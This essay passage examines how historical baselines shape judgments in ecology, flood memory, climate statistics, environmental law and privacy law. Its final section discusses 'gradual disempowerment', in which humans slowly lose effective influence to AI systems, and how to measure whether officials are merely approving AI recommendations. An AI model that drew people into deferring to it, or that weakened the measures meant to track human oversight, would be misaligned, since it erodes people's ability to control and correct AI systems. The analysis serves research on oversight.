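The choice of a starting date can also exclude some people's history. Alleway and colleagues point out that setting a baseline fixes when the state of a place begins to matter, and can imply that what came before did not. They mention the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, who wrote of a "Year Zero" in colonial thinking, the idea that the history of the land began when settlers arrived to tame it and that the people who already lived there had no part in it.

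Alleway and colleagues say that the idea of a pristine past has done practical harm. Colonisers used it to justify taking land, and portrayed Indigenous people as primitive, lazy or destructive of nature. Conservationists who believe that nature was healthiest without humans can repeat the injustice by removing people from places their ancestors looked after. Alleway and colleagues argue that most biodiversity loss came from the seizure and intensive use of land that Indigenous communities had used sustainably, rather than from humans arriving in an untouched wilderness. Their perspective article draws on other people's research for this claim, so its main contribution is the argument about how people use baselines.

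Saying that the baseline is not the target does little to answer this objection. Suppose a park's managers use the year of European settlement as their baseline and describe the land at that time as wilderness, when it was open woodland that existed because people had tended it for centuries. Even if the managers don't intend to restore it, they will misjudge what has been lost, because they have left out the people and their knowledge. Lowering the target would not correct their account, but adding earlier evidence and involving the descendants of those people could.

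What people consider familiar can also come from one group's past. European colonists introduced plants and animals partly to make their settlements feel more like home. Alleway and colleagues note that authorities in many places still stock rivers with invasive fish for anglers, although the harm to native wildlife is now obvious. An angler whose grandfather caught those fish may sincerely want to preserve a tradition. A biologist who wants to remove the fish can appeal to an older past, and so can an Indigenous community whose fishing depended on the native species.

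Schulte reviews studies of political nostalgia in the United States, Canada and England in which conservatives were more nostalgic for a time when society was more homogeneous, while liberals were more nostalgic for a time when it was more open to cultural diversity. In other research she describes, American liberals were strongly nostalgic for Obama's presidency. People with different political views can be nostalgic for different pasts, so anyone presenting a historical record has to say whose past it describes and who is missing from it.

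## How long does a record hold against daily experience?

Someone may accept an old record as accurate but see it only once, while she sees the present every day. Soga and Gaston warn that the effect of information is often limited and short-lived, citing one study, by Otto and Pensini (2017), in which more than 300 children at five Berlin schools filled in questionnaires. According to a summary by the Children & Nature Network, environmental knowledge explained 2% of the variation in the children's environmental behavior, while feeling connected to nature explained 69%. This supports the claim that the effect is limited, but the summary mentions no follow-up, so it provides no evidence that the effect is short-lived. The children's knowledge was also not specifically about the past.

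### After a few weeks or months

Two experiments on climate policy did go back to the same people. Fang and Innocenti (2023), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed videos to 2,688 American adults. One group learned how a carbon tax works when the government shares out the revenue equally. Another learned that 69% of Americans wanted the country to take steps towards carbon neutrality, a figure about two-thirds of participants had underestimated. A third group learned both, and a control group learned neither.

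Immediately after the videos, support for the tax was about 5 percentage points higher in the informed groups than in the control group, where it was 63%. Four to six months later, Fang and Innocenti surveyed 2,167 of the participants again, disguising the link with the first survey. Most of the gap had closed, mainly because support had risen in the control group. The videos seem to have led people to support the tax sooner than they otherwise would have.

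One effect did last. Among people who had learned both things, strong opposition to the tax was about 4 points lower at first and about 5 points lower at the follow-up. There was no evidence that they remembered what was in the videos, and many did not recall taking part in the first survey. A record might likewise keep influencing someone who has forgotten seeing it.

The other experiment took place in Germany around the 2021 election. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (2026), showed half of their 2,801 participants a page of poll results in which large majorities supported climate action. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of public support for climate action and for three specific policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than the control group's. Among people whose initial estimates were low, the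 difference for a carbon tax was about 8 points.

The change in belief lasted at least two weeks. The poll results also made some climate laws seem slightly more likely to pass, but that effect disappeared within two weeks. The results had no detectable effect on people's own opinions or plans, even immediately.

Neither experiment used a historical record. A follow-up to an experiment that does, such as the one with old maps of the Trossachs, will need to measure more than the gap between groups. Suppose fishers think of 50 fish as a normal day's catch, and those who have seen an old catch record think of 60. Over the next 20 years, both figures fall by 2% a year, to 33 and 40. The group that saw the record is still 20% higher, so comparing the groups would suggest that the effect had lasted in full. But that group now expects less than either group did at the start. The record would work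 as an anchor only if it kept their figure near 60 while catches fell.

### Seven floods on the Vltava

The best evidence over generations comes from floods, because the founders of a village had to decide how close to the water to build, and researchers can still measure what they chose. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They identified seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. For each flood, they compared how high settlements stood above the nearest watercourse if they were founded in the 25 years before it, the 25 years after it, or the 25 years after that.

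In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years, the average height of new settlements fell back to about its pre-flood level, and it showed no clear trend over the following two generations. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

Written accounts existed throughout this period. The chronicler Franciscus Pragensis used the word *diluvium*, or deluge, for a flood in Prague in the 1340s, according to *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*. Fanta and colleagues write that their results indicate information in chronicles does not affect how ordinary people behave, but they did not test this. They had no data on who knew about the chronicles, and few of the people founding a medieval village could have read one in Latin. They also note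 that officials did not systematically record and pass on detailed flood data until the 20th century. The study is therefore evidence about records that hardly anyone saw, and does not show that villagers would have ignored a chronicle read aloud to them.

The evidence for the 25-year effect also has weaknesses. Fanta and colleagues used the rest of the country as a control area, but the height of new settlements rose even more there than in the Vltava basin. They explain that many of the floods hit much of the control area too. That may be right, but without an unflooded area for comparison, they can't rule out other causes of the rise and fall. For example, the flood of 1655 came seven years after the Thirty Years' War, which had emptied many Bohemian villages and given people other reasons to change where they settled.

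As a second measure, the researchers checked whether new settlements lay within the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, but they could do this for only 252 settlements. The share inside the flood zone did not differ significantly before and after floods (p = 0.505), although the trend over the centuries did. A village can stand higher above the river than its predecessors and still be in the flood zone.

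Even if the pattern is real, forgetting may not fully explain it. Fanta and colleagues point out that people needed water every day, whereas an extreme flood came once in several generations. Later, industry needed rivers and the safer land was filling up. A miller's grandson could have known exactly how high the water once came and still decided that the site was worth the risk. In that case, his choice would have changed without any change in his belief about the past.

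Other estimates put the limit of living memory slightly later. Fanta and colleagues cite the historian Jan Vansina, who thought it was no more than three generations. The research on the floods of 1342–1343 uses a similar figure. A Strasbourg chronicler wrote that nobody alive had seen or heard of the Rhine rising so high, and the researchers inferred that such a flood came at most once in 100 years. This inference assumes that people's memories reached back 100 years, so it isn't independent evidence that they did.

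People probably forget a gradual loss sooner than a flood, because a flood frightens a whole village on the same day and strong emotion helps fix a memory. When a fish stock falls by 2% a year, there is no such day to remember. The Americans in Moore and colleagues' study stopped remarking on unusual cold within about five years.

### Marks that people walk past

Fanta and colleagues mention high-water marks on public buildings as one way people could have passed on the memory of a flood, but leave it to others to study the marks' influence. Such marks have an advantage over a chronicle because people see them without looking for them and don't need Latin to understand them.

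Japan's tsunami stones are the most famous example of a warning that people heeded. Hundreds of them stand along the country's coasts, and some record how far the water came. In Aneyoshi, a hamlet on the north-east coast, residents put up a stone after the 1933 tsunami with an instruction not to build homes below it. They followed it, and 78 years later the 2011 tsunami stopped below their houses. The warning had held roughly three times as long as the effect on the Vltava. Elsewhere on the same coast, people had built on low ground despite old stones and warnings, and the 2011 tsunami destroyed many of their homes.

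Aneyoshi became famous because its stone worked, so it can't show how often stones work. The hamlet was also unusual because tsunamis had almost wiped it out twice, in 1896 and 1933, and the few survivors would have had good reason to stay uphill even without a stone. A fair test would compare many villages with and without stones, taking account of how badly earlier tsunamis had hit them and how much safe land they had. It would also separate stones that only commemorate the dead from stones with instructions on where to build.

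Even when witnesses to a disaster are still alive, people may not act on what they remember. CVPK, a centre at the Czech university where Fanta and colleagues work, describes how The Economist compared their findings with the history of New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen in the state again. Hurricane Katrina devastated the city 40 years later, when many people who had lived through Betsy were still alive. Forty years is within the second generation, which fits the Vltava pattern but not the idea that a community stays careful until its last witnesses die.

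### When blue dots become rare

Experiments on perception suggest one reason why people's standards shift even when they know what is happening. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6% for the last 200 dots. These students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not change their judgments.

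Similarly, as big fish become rare, a fisher may start to call fish "big" that she would once have called medium. The effect also reversed when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and people became stricter about what they called blue. If this pattern holds for smog, people in a city where the air is getting dirtier would gradually stop calling mildly smoggy days polluted.

Knowing about the change did not prevent the shift. In one version with 39 students, Levari and colleagues told the decreasing group that blue dots would become less common. In another, with 91 students, they asked some to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The category of blue widened in every case. The bonus appeared to help, since the estimated shift was about 30% smaller for students given both the instruction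 and the bonus than for those given neither. With the instruction alone, the estimate was larger, which is hard to explain.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract by other researchers, reports two experiments that replicated the basic result, and finds that two older theories, from 1965 and 1984, predict the effect's size and timing. The effect may hold less widely outside colour judgements. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a later paper, notes findings that suggest it depends on social context.

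PsyPost's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (2022) describes a study that links the same effect to the way thin female bodies come to seem normal. Devine, one of the researchers, said that to counter this, the media may also need to show a wider range of bodies, not just stop endorsing thinness. He also urged caution about how far the findings generalise. If he is right, what people see every day shapes their expectations more than what others tell them is normal, so a record they see only once may not have a lasting effect.

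The most important qualification comes from *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the dot task online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people's idea of blue widened, as in the original study. When people learned after every dot whether their answer was correct, the effect reversed. They called fewer dots blue than before and even rejected some that were clearly blue.

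Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are answering "blue" less often, wonder whether they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious.

In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy after seeing clear examples of each. Those who began without feedback still widened their idea of "rounded" once rounded shapes became rare, which suggests that a single reference point may do little. Those who began with feedback did not widen it after the feedback stopped. The examples resemble a historical record seen once, while the feedback is more like a record checked at every judgement. But the examples were all clear cases, so they didn't help with borderline shapes. An old photograph of a huge grouper has the same limitation, because it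 doesn't show how small a fish can be and still count as big.

These experiments show how quickly a standard can shift, but judging dots for one session is very different from working at sea for a whole career. Feedback also requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Lyu and colleagues could do that by dividing the range of colours in the middle, but people disagree about what counts as a healthy reef. Because feedback pushed people past their original standard, the results are better evidence that checking influences a standard than that it keeps one steady.

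### Giving people a reason to look again

Fanta and colleagues suggest that information fades unless people repeat it about once a generation. They cite historians who think people need repeated experience, preferably every year, to remember a disaster properly. The feedback experiments also support repetition, though over minutes instead of decades. The experimental results suggest that showing people a record when they make a judgement would help more than showing it beforehand and relying on their memory.

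Lyu and colleagues propose that hospitals slip a few scans with known diagnoses into the normal workload of doctors who look for tumours, and tell the doctors straight away whether they read them correctly. A fisheries agency could try something similar with the people who judge the state of a stock. Each year they would rate a mixture of recent and old catches without knowing the dates, then compare their ratings of the old catches with those they gave in earlier years. If the same 1960s catch went from "average" to "excellent" over a decade, they would know that their standard had slipped. Lyu and colleagues do not know how well occasional feedback works, so the agency would have to test this first.

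Living witnesses can repeat a story, answer questions about it, and convey how frightening or abundant the past was. After they die, a community can keep telling their stories, as the fishing families of Curaçao and Bonaire seem to have done. Young fishers there had a reason to listen because they were learning to make a living from the same reefs. A recording of an old fisher might preserve some of the emotion that a graph leaves out, but people would still need a reason to play it.

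A physical record helps only if people notice it and know what to do about it. In the cafeteria trial, people forgot the banners. The stone in Aneyoshi is more useful than a plain memorial because it marks a line on the ground and links it to a decision every builder has to make. A slow decline in fish or birds has no such line, so someone has to create an occasion to use the record.

A routine can prompt people to use historical records. In eastern Australia, scientists use historical catch rates whenever they run the snapper assessment, even if no one involved remembers the fishery as it was. They could still drop those figures from a later version if they found them inconvenient, which is one reason to consider legally binding references.

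## Do historical records hold better when they are written into rules?

A historical reference written into a rule applies whether or not anyone wants to return to past conditions. But someone has to choose the reference and apply it, and comparing current conditions with it matters only if someone acts on the result.

### One year against several references

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement doesn't define "pre-industrial", but scientists generally use the average for 1850–1900. Weather reports usually compare the temperature instead with a "normal", the average over a recent 30-year period.

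The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, recommends updating the 30-year climate normal every ten years. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that farmers choosing crops and companies forecasting energy demand need to know what the climate is like now. For tracking climate change, the agency keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference. Until 2015, the standard periods did not overlap (1901–1930, 1931–1960, 1961–1990), so the normal changed only every 30 years. That year, WMO redefined the normal as the latest 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0.

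The choice of reference makes a large difference:

| Place and period | Against an older reference | Against 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| World, November 2024 to October 2025 | +1.50°C (pre-industrial) | +0.62°C |
| World, August 2026 | +1.65°C (pre-industrial) | +0.85°C |
| Germany, 2025 | +1.8°C (1961–1990) | +0.7°C |
| Germany, winter 2025–26 | +1.6°C (1961–1990) | +0.4°C |

The global figures are from Copernicus, the EU's climate service, as reported in IPMA's *October 2025* and Xinhua's *August 2026 becomes hottest month on record* (2026). The German figures are from the national weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, in its *Klimastatusbericht 2025* and *Deutschlandwetter Winter 2025 2026* (2026).

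May 2025 in Germany was 0.7°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average for the month but slightly cooler than the 1991–2020 average, so a forecaster could truthfully have called it warm or cool. The year as a whole was Germany's eighth warmest since 1881, but Deutscher Wetterdienst suggests that people often don't remember it as very warm because it followed a run of other warm years. The service offers no survey evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits the Twitter study, in which people seemed to judge the weather against the previous two to eight years.

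A moving normal can make steady warming look small indefinitely. Suppose the world warms by 0.02°C a year. The average over any 30 years then equals the temperature at the midpoint of the period, so:

difference from normal = 0.02°C × years since the midpoint

If the world warms steadily by 0.02°C a year, 2021 is 0.31°C warmer than normal, because the midpoint of the 1991–2020 average is 15.5 years earlier. By 2030 the difference is 0.49°C. Forecasters then switch to the 2001–2030 average, and in 2031 the difference drops back to 0.31°C. After a century, no year would have been more than half a degree above normal, although the world would have warmed by 2°C.

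The moving normal is useful for planning, but it's a poor way to tell viewers whether the weather is unusual. Forecasters could give both figures, or use a fixed reference as the US government's climate data centre (NCEI) does. Its *Assessing the Global Temperature and Precipitation in July 2026* (2026) puts that month's global temperature at 1.18°C above the 20th-century average.

The pre-industrial reference has lasted, and it makes the failure to limit warming easy to see, but it hasn't kept temperatures down. According to ECMWF's *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show*, long-term warming is now about 1.4°C and could reach 1.5°C by the end of this decade, more than ten years sooner than the rate of warming in 2015 implied. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that 2026 will almost certainly be the second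 calendar year above that level. The Paris limit applies to the long-term average, so one or two such years don't breach it, but the director of the Copernicus climate service says the world is "bound to pass it".

The exact reference also matters more as warming nears the limit. The UN's climate panel estimates that the world may already have warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and the late 19th century. That amount mattered little when warming was 0.5°C, but at 1.4°C it could determine whether the world has passed the limit.

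Governments have much more freedom over their own pledges, because the Paris Agreement lets each country choose the year against which it measures its emissions. The EU uses 1990, while Japan uses 2013, when most of its nuclear plants were shut and its emissions were near their peak. Japan's pledge to cut emissions by 46% from 2013 levels by 2030 amounts to a cut of only about 40% from 1990 levels. Countries have therefore agreed on a reference for the global temperature, which none of them controls alone, but not for their own emissions.

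### Rivers as they would be without us

The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, goes further by making governments grade their rivers, lakes and coastal waters against an almost undisturbed state. Scientists first sort waters into types, such as small lowland rivers on chalk. For each type they work out reference conditions, meaning the plants, animals and water quality they would expect with little or no human disturbance. They can do this by studying the few remaining undisturbed sites, by using historical data and models, or, if neither is possible, by expert judgement. They then compare the present with the reference:

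ecological quality ratio = observed value / reference value

A ratio near 1 means high status and one near 0 means bad status, with good, moderate and poor in between. Danish scientists, for example, have used surveys from around 1900 to work out how deep eelgrass once grew. Light reaches further down in clear water, so the depth is a sign of water quality. Suppose eelgrass in a bay reached 8 metres in 1900 and reaches 4 metres now, a ratio of 0.5. If good status starts at 0.74, the bay fails, and it will pass when the eelgrass reaches about 5.9 metres. The law requires good status, so the government doesn't have to restore the eelgrass to its 1900 depth.

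The reference is only partly fixed. Official guidance from 2003 accepts any past or present state without the effects of major industrialisation, urbanisation and intensive farming, and sets no date. Governments can also designate waters as artificial or "heavily modified" and measure them against the best condition possible given how people use them. The Netherlands has put more than 90% of its waters in these two categories. Many of them are canals and ditches, but a government that expects to miss its targets has a reason to apply the labels broadly.

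Waters were originally due to reach good status by 2015, with extensions generally possible until 2027. The European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that only 37% of surface waters had good or high ecological status. The grades still affect decisions. When Germany planned to deepen the river Weser for larger ships, an environmental group challenged the plan, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments must generally refuse permission for projects that would lower a water's status. The group could rely on this legal duty to oppose the dredging, whereas an old photograph could only have shown residents that the river had changed.

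The EU's Nature Restoration Regulation of 2024 uses historical records more loosely. Governments must re-establish lost habitats until each covers its "favourable reference area", the minimum it needs to survive in the long term. When they calculate this area, they must consider both records of where the habitat used to be and the expected effects of climate change. The European Commission had proposed that they consider losses over at least the last 70 years, but the final text sets no minimum period. A government can therefore consider the records and still conclude that a much smaller area is enough. The regulation gave governments until September 2026 to submit draft plans, so it is too early to know how much difference the records make.

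For farmland birds, the same regulation uses a very recent baseline, setting each country's index of common farmland birds at 100 in September 2025. Countries that have historically lost more of these birds should aim for 130 by 2050, and the others for 115. Past losses therefore determine which target a country gets, but both targets are measured from the already depleted population. Rigal and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Europe's farmland birds had declined by 57% between 1980 and 2016. If a country's numbers had fallen by that much, from 100 to 43, a 30% rise would bring them back only to 56.

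### Do old data lead to higher targets?

In fisheries, the start date of a data series can reverse the conclusion about whether a stock has met its target. *From archives to conservation* (McClenachan, Ferretti and Baum, 2012) gives the example of bluefin tuna in the western Atlantic. The stock was at only 15% of its target when judged on data from 1970 onwards, but above its target when the 1970s were left out. More young fish joined the stock in that decade, so including it implies that the sea can support many more tuna.

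Scientists quite often leave early data out of fish stock assessments. In an analysis that McClenachan and colleagues cite, 32% of assessments of North Atlantic fish stocks had dropped early years that previous assessments had used, losing 24 years on average. For Icelandic cod, the missing years were 1928–1954, when the stock was on average six times its recent size. Scientists can have good reasons to drop early years, such as a change in survey methods, but doing so usually makes the present stock look healthier.

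A long series also shows how close a recovering population is to its original size. Antarctic blue whales increased by about 7% a year from 1974 to 2004, so their population grew more than sevenfold. Whaling logbooks showed that it was still less than 1% of its size before commercial whaling.

However, short and long series don't always come from the same places. The number of nesting hawksbill turtles had fallen by 91% on average on beaches with 52 to 107 years of data, but had risen by 333% on beaches with 8 to 31 years. Some of this gap may exist because people started monitoring certain beaches when they began to protect them.

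McClenachan and colleagues conclude that leaving out historical data typically leads to lower recovery targets and higher fishing quotas. Their examples show convincingly that the data change the calculation, but not what agencies do with the result, because the paper is a review and includes no comparison between agencies that used old data and similar ones that didn't. The paper also describes setting a recovery target as a political decision.

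Some US recovery plans for endangered species include historical targets. The plan for the smalltooth sawfish requires at least 25% of the mangrove habitat visible in aerial photographs from 1940 to be available before the fish can lose its protection. McClenachan and colleagues call such targets legally binding, but later in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that recovery plans don't bind the government. The court allowed officials to remove a West Virginia flying squirrel from the endangered list without meeting the criteria in its plan.

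The Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea, is a case in which the history was available but governments didn't use it. Plumeridge and Roberts, in *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome* (2017), searched 19th-century government inquiries for accounts of its fisheries. In 1840 one boat could catch over a tonne of halibut there in a day. From 2006 to 2009, the boats fishing the British part of the bank landed about two tonnes a year between them. Cod landings fell by 98%, from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to an average of 114 tonnes. (A table in the paper gives a decline of 84%, which doesn't match these figures.)

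Britain, Germany and the Netherlands all protect parts of the bank, but officials based their objectives on surveys from recent decades. An intergovernmental group said it lacked information on what condition to aim for and planned to get it from new surveys. As Plumeridge and Roberts point out, more surveys of a depleted seabed can't show what it was like before. *Behind the headlines* (Sheehan and Attrill, 2025) compares the problem to measuring a bulldozer's effect on a flower bed that other bulldozers have already crossed.

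Line fishermen at the first inquiry had a motive to exaggerate the decline because they wanted restrictions on trawlers, though witnesses from different ports told similar stories. Landings are also an imperfect measure of the decline, since they depend on quotas and on how much people fish. But these problems do not easily explain why a fleet later took a year to catch as much halibut as one boat had once caught in two days.

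Strong protection did not require a historical target. Marine Conservation Society's *Marine unprotected areas* found more than 2,500 hours of fishing with gear that works on or near the seabed in the British protected area between 2015 and 2018. In 2022 the UK banned trawling and dredging of the seabed there. A historical baseline still matters for judging the results, because almost any increase will look like a success compared with a survey from the 2010s.

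Jones found a partial counterexample in interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who managed, monitored or set targets for birds in England. Experience made no detectable difference to their targets and had no significant effect on their estimates of the current and peak numbers of six species. Further analysis suggested that any difference a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice.

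This is good news about generational amnesia among managers, but it doesn't show that their targets were high enough. If old and new managers all rely on national bird counts that began in the 1970s, they will agree, but they may all underestimate how many birds there were before then. Shared data can stop a baseline from shifting further without correcting the shift that happened before the data began.

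Managers also have reasons to be wary of older evidence. *Changing perceptions* (Thurstan and Klein, 2016) reports that people may see historical data as biased, imprecise or incompatible with modern series, and that these concerns have some basis. A rule that requires officials to consider old records would at least make them explain why they rejected a particular record.

### When the last approval becomes the baseline

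Rules can also cause a baseline to shift. Before approving a mine or a dam, many governments require an environmental assessment that compares the project's expected effects with a baseline. If a mine's owner later applies for an extension, the assessor may use the site's current condition, including the existing mine, as the baseline.

Suppose a mine takes 80 hectares of a 1,000-hectare caribou pasture, and the owner then asks for three extensions of 80 hectares each. The four losses are 8%, 8.7%, 9.5% and 10.5% of the pasture remaining each time. A regulator who rejects any loss above 15% would approve all four. Together they take 32% of the original pasture, which the same regulator would have rejected as a single project.

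In *When projects change after assessment*, Ehrlich calls this a creeping baseline. He manages assessments for a review board in Canada's Northwest Territories, and one of his examples is the Diavik diamond mine. At the original hearings in the late 1990s, Indigenous elders described the unspoiled island where the company wanted to dig, which they knew from experience. By 2018, when the company proposed a major change to the mine, those elders had died, and a generation had grown up knowing the island as an industrial site. Some things that had been controversial the first time were less so the second. Ehrlich thinks this was partly because people's frame of reference had changed, though he doesn't measure that effect.

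The board dealt with this by using two references, which is sensible because each answers a different question. "Background" meant the island in 2018, with the existing mine, and the board used it to judge what the new proposal would add. "Baseline" meant conditions before any industry in the area, and the board used it to judge the combined effect of everything built since. The board also treated Indigenous knowledge of the earlier landscape as important evidence.

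Undefined terms can undermine a rule based on historical records. Ehrlich found no agreement in the literature on what "baseline" means. In one case, a company used the word both for conditions before any development and for conditions after a large mine had opened, and either would satisfy a law that requires only "a baseline".

For some projects, the board went beyond documents and required developers to support camps where Indigenous families could hunt, teach and do research near the mine. The camps were meant to preserve knowledge of the land while the mine operated. They address the loss of memory over generations more directly than a filed report does, because people keep using the place.

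### Privacy as it was in 1791

American judges have tried to preserve a past level of privacy, which is much harder to measure than fish stocks. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people from unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have mainly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. If people get used to being watched, they may expect less privacy, and the law would then protect less of it.

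The Supreme Court warned in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people might stop expecting privacy at home if the government announced on national television that it would enter any home without a warrant. The Court said it would then need another way to decide what the Fourth Amendment protects.

In two later cases, the Court looked to the past. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court ruled by five votes to four that this was a search. It said its rule would preserve "that degree of privacy against government" that existed when the amendment was adopted. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court quoted *Kyllo* and ruled, again by five to four, that investigators generally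 need a warrant for such records. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that before digital technology, police could follow a suspect for a short time, but doing so for months was difficult and expensive, which had given people some privacy.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr had proposed a general explanation for such decisions in 2011, in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. He argued that courts tighten the rules when a new technology or social practice makes it much easier for the government to get evidence, and loosen them when it becomes much harder, in trying to restore the earlier balance of power. Cars, for example, let suspects drive away with evidence while an officer went to get a warrant, so in 1925 the Court allowed police to search a car without one if they had good reason to think it held illegal goods. Kerr thought judges were right to do this because it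 lets them respond to new technology while keeping the level of protection fairly steady, even if they disagree about what privacy is for.

The theory helps explain why keeping an old rule word for word may not preserve what it protected. A rule that lets police follow anyone in public left most people unfollowed when following someone took a team of officers, but the same rule lets police follow everyone once a computer can do it.

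Critics doubt that the past can settle what the Fourth Amendment should protect. David Sklansky argued in 2015 that neither the amendment's history nor an attempt to preserve the old amount of privacy removes the need to decide what kind of privacy is worth protecting. The old amount is also hard to establish, because the United States had no modern police forces in 1791 and nobody measured privacy. *Kyllo* refers to the founding era and *Carpenter* to the time before digital tracking, so a judge could get a different answer from each. The old balance was unfair to enslaved people, who had almost no protection from searches. Judges can also describe most rulings as restoring some earlier balance, so the theory may explain decisions better than it constrains them.

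The rule in *Kyllo* itself contains a moving reference, because it applies at least to devices that are not "in general public use". Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone, so the protection could weaken as such cameras spread, even if the wording of the ruling stays the same.

In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether a court ruling changes what people expect. They surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Just after the decision, the 40% or so who had heard of it expected slightly more privacy for what was on their phones than people had before, but the rest did not. The effect had disappeared when the survey was repeated a year later, and a final survey followed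 two years after the ruling.

The police still needed a warrant, however, so the rule went on protecting people long after it had stopped influencing what they expected. This is the best argument for writing a standard into law. The result also suggests that people wouldn't immediately lower their expectations to match a bad ruling, which is mildly reassuring. But the study covered only one decision, which increased protection. It can't show how decades of everyday surveillance would change people's expectations, or whether voters would keep defending a rule that protected something they no longer missed.

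### Who can move the reference?

A rule changes only when someone changes it, while a memory can fade without anyone deciding that it should. Opponents of a rule change therefore have a chance to object, and when several parties share a reference, one of them can't change it alone. For example, when the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, the other countries kept the temperature limits and the pre-industrial reference.

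Technical changes to a baseline attract less attention than changes to the law. Probably few people outside meteorology noticed in 2015 that climate normals would be updated every ten years instead of every 30. A minister abolishing a legal reference to the cod stocks of the 1930s would have to defend the change in parliament, but a scientist who starts the data in 1955 may only have to mention it in a footnote. A law meant to hold a baseline therefore needs to specify the data and the starting date as well as the target, and to require a public explanation when anyone changes them.

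## What could be recorded about human decision-making before AI?

The EU can grade a Danish bay against its condition around 1900 because people measured how deep the eelgrass grew then. No one appears to have made a comparable record of how people make decisions, although AI systems now play a part in many of them. The lack of such a record matters most if people lose influence slowly.

### Losing influence by small steps

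*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. AI would become cheaper or better than a person in one role after another. A firm that let AI choose its suppliers would have an advantage over one that waited for a manager to decide, and a government that automated its offices would save money. Each step would make sense to whoever took it, even if nobody intended the overall result.

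People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have less visible influence, because governments and firms need their work, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. States that live off oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, other states could end up in a similar position.

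This argument is about the future, and it includes the concession that individual people still make the decisions behind most economic activity. People can also hand over a task without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a company that has an AI system handle its invoices has lost very little control if it could take the work back next month.

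We can tell whether people are losing influence only if we know how much they had before. Kulveit and colleagues say that many of these systems have no external reference point, and that people can easily overlook the influence that comes from being needed because nobody has ever seen a society without it. An official who starts work in 2040 and approves nearly everything an AI system recommends may assume that officials always worked this way.

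### Signing off and deciding

Formal influence is the authority to decide, while effective influence is the degree to which a person's judgement changes the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a parliament could keep its formal influence but lose much of its effective influence. Politicians would still pass the laws, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

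In an invented example, an official in a benefits office signs off every claim after seeing a recommended outcome. Junior caseworkers make the recommendations in the first year, and an AI system makes them in the second.

| Invented benefits office | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims signed off by an official | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Departures from the recommended outcome | 120 | 4 |

The officials' formal influence is the same in both years. Their effective influence seems to have almost disappeared, but the table alone can't show that. Perhaps the junior caseworkers got 120 claims wrong, the AI system got only four wrong, and the officials corrected every mistake in both years. Or perhaps the AI system got 100 claims wrong and the officials missed at least 96 of them. There would be four departures in either case.

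To find out, the office could ask experienced officials to decide 200 randomly chosen claims without seeing the recommendation. Suppose they disagree with the AI system on 20 of them. Officials who see the recommendation depart from it in only one claim in 250, so most of them are probably following it in cases where they would otherwise have decided differently. It would take a further review to determine who was right about those 20 claims.

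Influence can also move from one person to another. If a minister changes the eligibility rules and the AI system applies them to every claim the next morning, the minister may have gained influence and the officials lost it. Counting departures at the official's desk would not show this shift.

### What a useful record would contain

A record of decision-making before AI would need at least five kinds of information. A change in any of them could show that humans have lost influence, but it could also have a more ordinary cause.

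| What to record | What a change might reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the authority to decide, and who could overrule them | Control has passed to whoever runs the system | A routine reorganisation |
| How long people considered each case | Officials approve claims without reading them | Clearer files |
| How often they departed from a recommendation | Their judgement rarely changes the outcome | Better recommendations |
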